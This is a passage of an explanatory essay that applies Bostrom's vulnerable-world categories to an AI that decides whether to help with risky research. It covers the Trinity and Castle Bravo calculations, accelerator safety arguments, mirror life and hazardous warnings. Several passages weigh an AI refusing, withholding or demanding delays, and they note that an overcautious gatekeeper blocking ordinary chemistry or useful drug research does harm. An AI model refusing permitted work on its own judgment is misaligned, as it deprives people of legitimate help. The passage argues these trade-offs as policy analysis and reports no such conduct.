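An AI could do more about Type-2b vulnerabilities by finding substitutes than by refusing requests. In the $100 example, a clean alternative that earns people $95 would reduce the extra gain from the harmful act to $5. A $6 tax would then be enough to stop the act, and it would be much easier to pass than a $101 tax.

Substitutes also work better than altruism in Bostrom's model. If a harmful act saves people 3 per cent of their income, doubling what they would give up to avoid causing harm from 1 to 2 per cent doesn't prevent the disaster, but a substitute that cuts the saving to 0.5 per cent does. Across savings from 1 to 100 per cent of income, a tenfold cut would prevent half of the disasters, while doubling altruism would prevent 15 per cent. A better battery could plausibly cut oil's advantage that much for some uses, but no known method makes people ten times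 more generous.

An AI could also help monitor emissions, for example by combining satellite images with air measurements to find an illegal factory or a leaking pipeline. This would make treaties easier to enforce, though it wouldn't persuade a reluctant government to sign one.

An overcautious gatekeeper could slow the search for cleaner fuels and coolants by blocking much of ordinary chemistry.

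Substitutes can also be harmful. Bartels explains in *The Ozone Hole Is Steadily Shrinking because of Global Efforts* that hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many CFCs, don't damage the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. Governments had to amend the Montreal Protocol to reduce HFC use. Carbon News reports that 164 parties have ratified the amendment, which could avoid up to 0.5 degrees of warming by 2100. An AI that proposed a substitute would therefore need to estimate the effects of using it worldwide, just as it would for a product it was considering withholding.

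Some climate remedies might be worth withholding. Bostrom advises against developing any form of geoengineering (deliberate alteration of the climate) that would let one person change the climate drastically. If an AI discovered such a method while looking for a cure for global warming, it would have found a Type-1 danger, and the stronger case for secrecy would apply.

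## Technologies that destroy by accident

In a Type-0 ("surprising strangelets") vulnerability, well-meaning people accidentally set off a disaster by using a new technology. They have no motive to ignore a warning, so an AI that knew of the danger could often prevent the disaster by telling them, but the AI may not know of the danger either.

Bostrom reserves the Type-0 label for bad luck, where the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had coordinated perfectly with rivals. He calls Type-0 the limiting case of Type-1, in which the number of malicious people needed for a disaster is zero. He thinks the risk of such an accident is usually negligible but could be significant when a technology creates conditions that have never existed before.

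### Two nuclear calculations

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realized that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything in the Earth's history, and wondered whether it might ignite the atmosphere. Nitrogen nuclei in the air might fuse and release enough heat to make nearby nuclei fuse too. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Robert Oppenheimer took a train to discuss this with Arthur Compton, an expert on how very hot gases cool, and the two decided that they needed more experiments. Another physicist, Hans Bethe, estimated that a chain reaction was very unlikely. But nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse when the first bomb was tested, at Trinity in July 1945.

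Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument a year later in a secret report, LA-602. A fusion reaction spreads only if it produces energy faster than it loses it. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that hot electrons would radiate away, and made pessimistic assumptions wherever they were unsure. The losses were always larger. The margin shrank at extremely high temperatures, but only bombs far bigger than those then planned could reach those temperatures. The report still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

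In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to take the missing measurements. The results showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed, so the safety margin was wider than they had thought. According to Wiescher and Langanke, nobody told the experimenters directly why the data mattered because of security rules. Such secrecy makes accidents more likely, since people who don't know what a measurement is for are less likely to notice that they should be measuring something else.

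Scientists made a serious mistake in a different calculation. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15. They had assumed that only the lithium-6 in the fuel would contribute to the explosion, but the lithium-7 contributed more. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024) reports that the authorities had to evacuate more than 230 people from nearby atolls, and that one atoll, Rongelap, became uninhabitable. Fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died.

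Bostrom considers it lucky that the scientists got the lithium calculation wrong and not the one about the atmosphere. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because the atmosphere calculation had a much larger margin for error. A mistake of a factor of two and a half ruined the Castle Bravo forecast, but at the temperatures bombs actually reach, a mistake that size wouldn't have brought the atmosphere close to igniting. Still, Castle Bravo shows that excellent scientists can overlook something important even when they know lives depend on it.

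### Does the AI know about the danger?

If an AI had known in 1954 that lithium-7 would add 9 megatons to the bomb's yield, it could have told the designers. They didn't want the extra yield, so they would presumably have made the bomb smaller or evacuated the islands first. Refusing to help without explaining why would have been much less useful, because the designers could have finished the bomb themselves and made the same mistake.

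An AI's warning works only if people believe it. Scientists who have spent years on a machine want to hear that it is safe, and the people who fund them may care more about discovery than taxpayers do. The AI would need to give reasons that skeptical experts could check. This could be difficult if it understood physics that nobody else did, but refusing to help might at least gain time.

If the AI has missed the danger too, it has no reason to withhold anything. It may even make an accident more likely by speeding up research. If each new technology has a one in 10,000 chance of hiding a catastrophe and people invent 100 of them a year, the risk is about 1 per cent a year. With ten times as many inventions, it is nearly 10 per cent. The AI could also be the technology with the hidden danger. If developers all wrongly agreed that a superintelligent system was safe, launching it would be a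 Type-0 disaster, and they couldn't rely on the system to warn them about itself.

The AI will often be unsure whether a project is dangerous. It can refuse as a precaution, but most of its refusals may be false alarms. Suppose one research project in ten million would devastate civilization, and the AI flags 90 per cent of the dangerous projects and 1 per cent of the safe ones. A flagged project would have about a 1 in 110,000 chance of being dangerous. But if devastation means that 15 per cent of humanity dies, that chance amounts to about 11,000 expected deaths, so the AI should probably still refuse unless the project is extremely valuable. If dangerous projects are a thousand times rarer, the expected toll is about 11 deaths, and refusing to help with a promising cancer drug would probably do more harm than good. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth.

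Governments face the same problem. In 2025 the American government ordered a pause on research that might make pathogens more dangerous, partly because it feared a laboratory accident. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects remain suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which is unlikely to cause a global catastrophe because it spreads slowly and is treatable.

An AI can reduce the harm from false alarms by asking for a delay. It might decline to help until someone makes a particular measurement, as the Oak Ridge scientists eventually did for nitrogen. Waiting a few years does much less harm than abandoning a useful technology, and the measurement could resolve the doubt.

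### When the safety argument may be wrong

Particle accelerators are the best-studied possible source of a Type-0 disaster. Physicists have speculated that a collision might produce a strangelet, a small clump of "strange matter" that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. If strangelets exist, are stable and have the wrong electric charge, one might consume the Earth. Physicists reviewed this danger before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York.

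The main reassurance came from cosmic rays, which have struck the Moon at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. But a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass straight through the Moon, while one made in an accelerator could be slow enough to interact with the matter around it. An influential 1999 review therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Dangerous strangelets from those collisions would slow down, end up inside new stars and make them explode, so the observed rate of exploding stars limits how common such strangelets can be. The review put the risk at less than two in a billion for each year of RHIC's operation.

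Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a figure at face value. A safety report estimates the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is correct. To get the actual chance, one also has to allow for the argument being wrong. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A)$$

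Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. There is a one in a thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and if it does, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The total is

$$(0.999 \times 10^{-9}) + (10^{-3} \times 10^{-3}) \approx 10^{-6}$$

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. In a world of 8.2 billion people, the expected number of deaths rises from about 8 to about 8,200. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

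This is also why an even smaller calculated risk makes little difference. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ that black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider, Europe's biggest accelerator, would cause a disaster. With the same chance of a flaw, the total risk would still be about one in a million.

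Assuming a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one and ten in every thousand biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones. The strangelet argument needed about 30 steps, and an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong.

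In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if accelerators or cosmic rays routinely destroyed planets, the remaining observers would see no sign of danger in their own planet's history. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this effect and still put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, so the mistake was harmless. But their correction relies on a complex model of how planets form, and that model could also be wrong.

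Ord and colleagues address the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two tiny risks cancel out. A more serious objection is that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is if the safety argument fails. A faulty proof that something is harmless doesn't make it dangerous, and the true figure could be far below one in a thousand. The example shows that a very low estimate needs more support than a single argument can give, but it doesn't show that accelerators are unsafe.

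### What a better reviewer would change

An AI that checked safety arguments more reliably than people do would reduce $P(\neg A)$, the chance of an undetected flaw. How much it would help depends on the kind of flaw. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the underlying theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, and in the calculations. Castle Bravo was a model error, because the designers understood the physics but left out a reaction.

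An AI should be good at finding arithmetical slips, and it might also notice an untested assumption, such as the one about lithium-7. A gap in physics itself would be much harder for it to spot, especially if it had learned from the same textbooks as everyone else. The table continues the example above. The detection rates are invented, and in the second row a quarter of all flaws are assumed to be gaps in physics.

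| Support for the safety claim | Chance of a remaining flaw | Total risk per billion |
|---|---|---|
| One argument | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One argument, and an AI that finds 99% of other flaws but no gaps in physics | 1 in 3,900 | 260 |
| One argument, and an AI that finds 99% of all flaws | 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
| Two fully independent arguments | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 |

A second independent argument can therefore be more valuable than a very good check of the first. The 2008 review of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider made three arguments for safety. The first was that any black holes would evaporate at once. The second was that black holes that didn't evaporate would probably keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. The third was that even if both of these points were wrong, dangerous black holes would have destroyed certain old stars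 that astronomers can still see. An AI might do more for safety by looking for new arguments like these than by refusing to discuss the experiment.

The benefit could disappear if AI also made risky experiments much more common. In the table, an AI that can't find gaps in physics reduces the risk of each experiment to about a quarter of what it was without the AI. If scientists then ran ten times as many of these experiments, the total risk would be about two and a half times its level without the AI.

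### Warning people without informing attackers

A public warning can stop careful scientists, but someone who wants mass destruction may also learn from it where to look. A Type-0 vulnerability could then become a Type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can itself be dangerous because it may produce information that is hazardous to spread.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that some laboratory will cause a disaster by accident, and that a public warning would cut this to 1 per cent. The warning is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of a deliberate disaster by more than 9 percentage points. A warning about an accelerator easily passes this test, because a lone attacker can't build one. A warning that ordinary kitchen ingredients could make a bomb might fail it, because thousands of people could act on it.

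The AI could instead warn only the laboratories closest to the danger. This works best when there are few of them and the AI can identify them all, since each additional recipient might leak the secret and any laboratory it missed might continue its work. The AI could also publish the warning without the details. When Nielsen turned a talk into the essay *Which Future?*, he similarly removed a section on specific viruses, even though all of the material was already public. He acknowledges that critics can dismiss such a warning as too vague.

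### Mirror life

Scientists have already had to make this choice about mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in living things. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and most of life's key sugars are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars instead.

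In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they were safe, and published a 299-page technical report with the warning. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains their reasoning. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might all fail to mount an immune response to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep natural bacteria in check might not affect it either. It would find fewer usable nutrients, but a sufficiently robust one might still spread.

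Several of the scientists had wanted to create mirror life themselves. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that they included recipients of a $3 million grant from the US National Science Foundation, awarded in 2019, to design, build and safely deploy mirror cells. The biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay had once hoped to help create mirror life and now argued against it. This is how a warning should work in a Type-0 case. The scientists had misjudged the danger, and most of them needed only a convincing argument to change their plans.

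The danger is still uncertain. Asimov Press notes that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report. British government advisers have pointed out that a mirror bacterium's reversed molecules might make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. Some of these questions can't be settled without making the organism, which the warning is meant to prevent. Mirror organisms themselves seem to have hardly any practical use, so society would lose little by giving them up, even if the warning is a false alarm.

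Giving up all research on mirror molecules would be a much greater loss. They break down slowly in the body, which makes them useful in medicine. Etelcalcetide, a drug for some dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. Scientists disagree about how far short of a mirror bacterium research should stop, and RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* says there is no established way to decide which research to restrict. An AI gatekeeper would face the same problem. It could sensibly answer questions about a single mirror drug and refuse to help assemble a self-replicating cell, but much of the research in between is useful for both.

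Warning the public was probably the right choice, even though it drew attention to the organism. In 2024 the scientists thought that creating mirror life was at least a decade away and would take a large investment, so a lone attacker could do little with the idea. It was also too late to keep the idea secret, because some laboratories had openly described a mirror cell as a goal. A RAND strategy published in 2026 calls secrecy "infeasible and destabilizing" and recommends open cooperation, especially with China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. The strategy acknowledges that some people might pursue mirror life because they reject the warning or think they can control the risk, and that others might want it as a weapon. More evidence of the danger might persuade the first two groups, but it could encourage those who want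 a weapon.

The Straits Times reports that Amodei argued in January 2026 that a sufficiently powerful AI model could make a mirror bacterium possible considerably sooner. An AI that refused to help build one would prevent this speedup, at least until another capable model helped. The danger is publicly known, so the AI could explain why it was refusing.

Governments have so far restricted funding for mirror life more than the research itself. In March 2026 a scientific advisory board to the UN Secretary-General called the risks of self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium. On July 20 the White House approved a policy that bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. It was due to take effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). The policy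 also sets up a group to monitor AI in biology. It doesn't ban the use of AI in hazardous projects, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). No binding global prohibition exists, and a privately funded laboratory could still try to make a mirror organism.

### A known risk in wartime

A warning may not stop people who are racing a rival. In Bostrom's "Castle Bravissimo" scenario, a nuclear explosion can ignite the atmosphere. In a wartime version, which he classes as Type-2a, the Manhattan Project's scientists know of a 1 per cent risk and would need another ten years of study to settle the question, but they fear that Germany won't wait.

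The choice is worse than it first appears, because the danger lies in the air and not in the American bomb. If the atmosphere can ignite, a German test would ignite it too. Suppose the end of the world counts as a loss of 100 and a German nuclear monopoly as a loss of 10. Testing now has an expected loss of $0.01 \times 100 = 1$. If the Americans wait, and Germany tests a bomb with probability $q$, the expected loss is

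$$q\,(0.01 \times 100 + 0.99 \times 10) = 10.9\,q$$

Testing seems better once $q$, the chance that Germany will test, is above about 9 per cent. A more cautious person might count the end of the world as a far greater loss. Compton later took this view, saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. If the end of the world counts as 10,000 instead of 100, the expected loss is 100 from testing and $109.9\,q$ from waiting, so the Americans should wait unless they are more than 91 per cent sure that Germany will test.

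An AI that refused to help the Americans would have done little about the German test. Giving both sides the calculation might have achieved more, since neither wanted to burn the atmosphere. But it would also have revealed to Germany that the Americans were working on a bomb. Bostrom cites an account by Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, suggesting that the physicist Werner Heisenberg had already discussed a runaway chain reaction with Hitler, and that the possibility may have made Hitler less keen on building a bomb.
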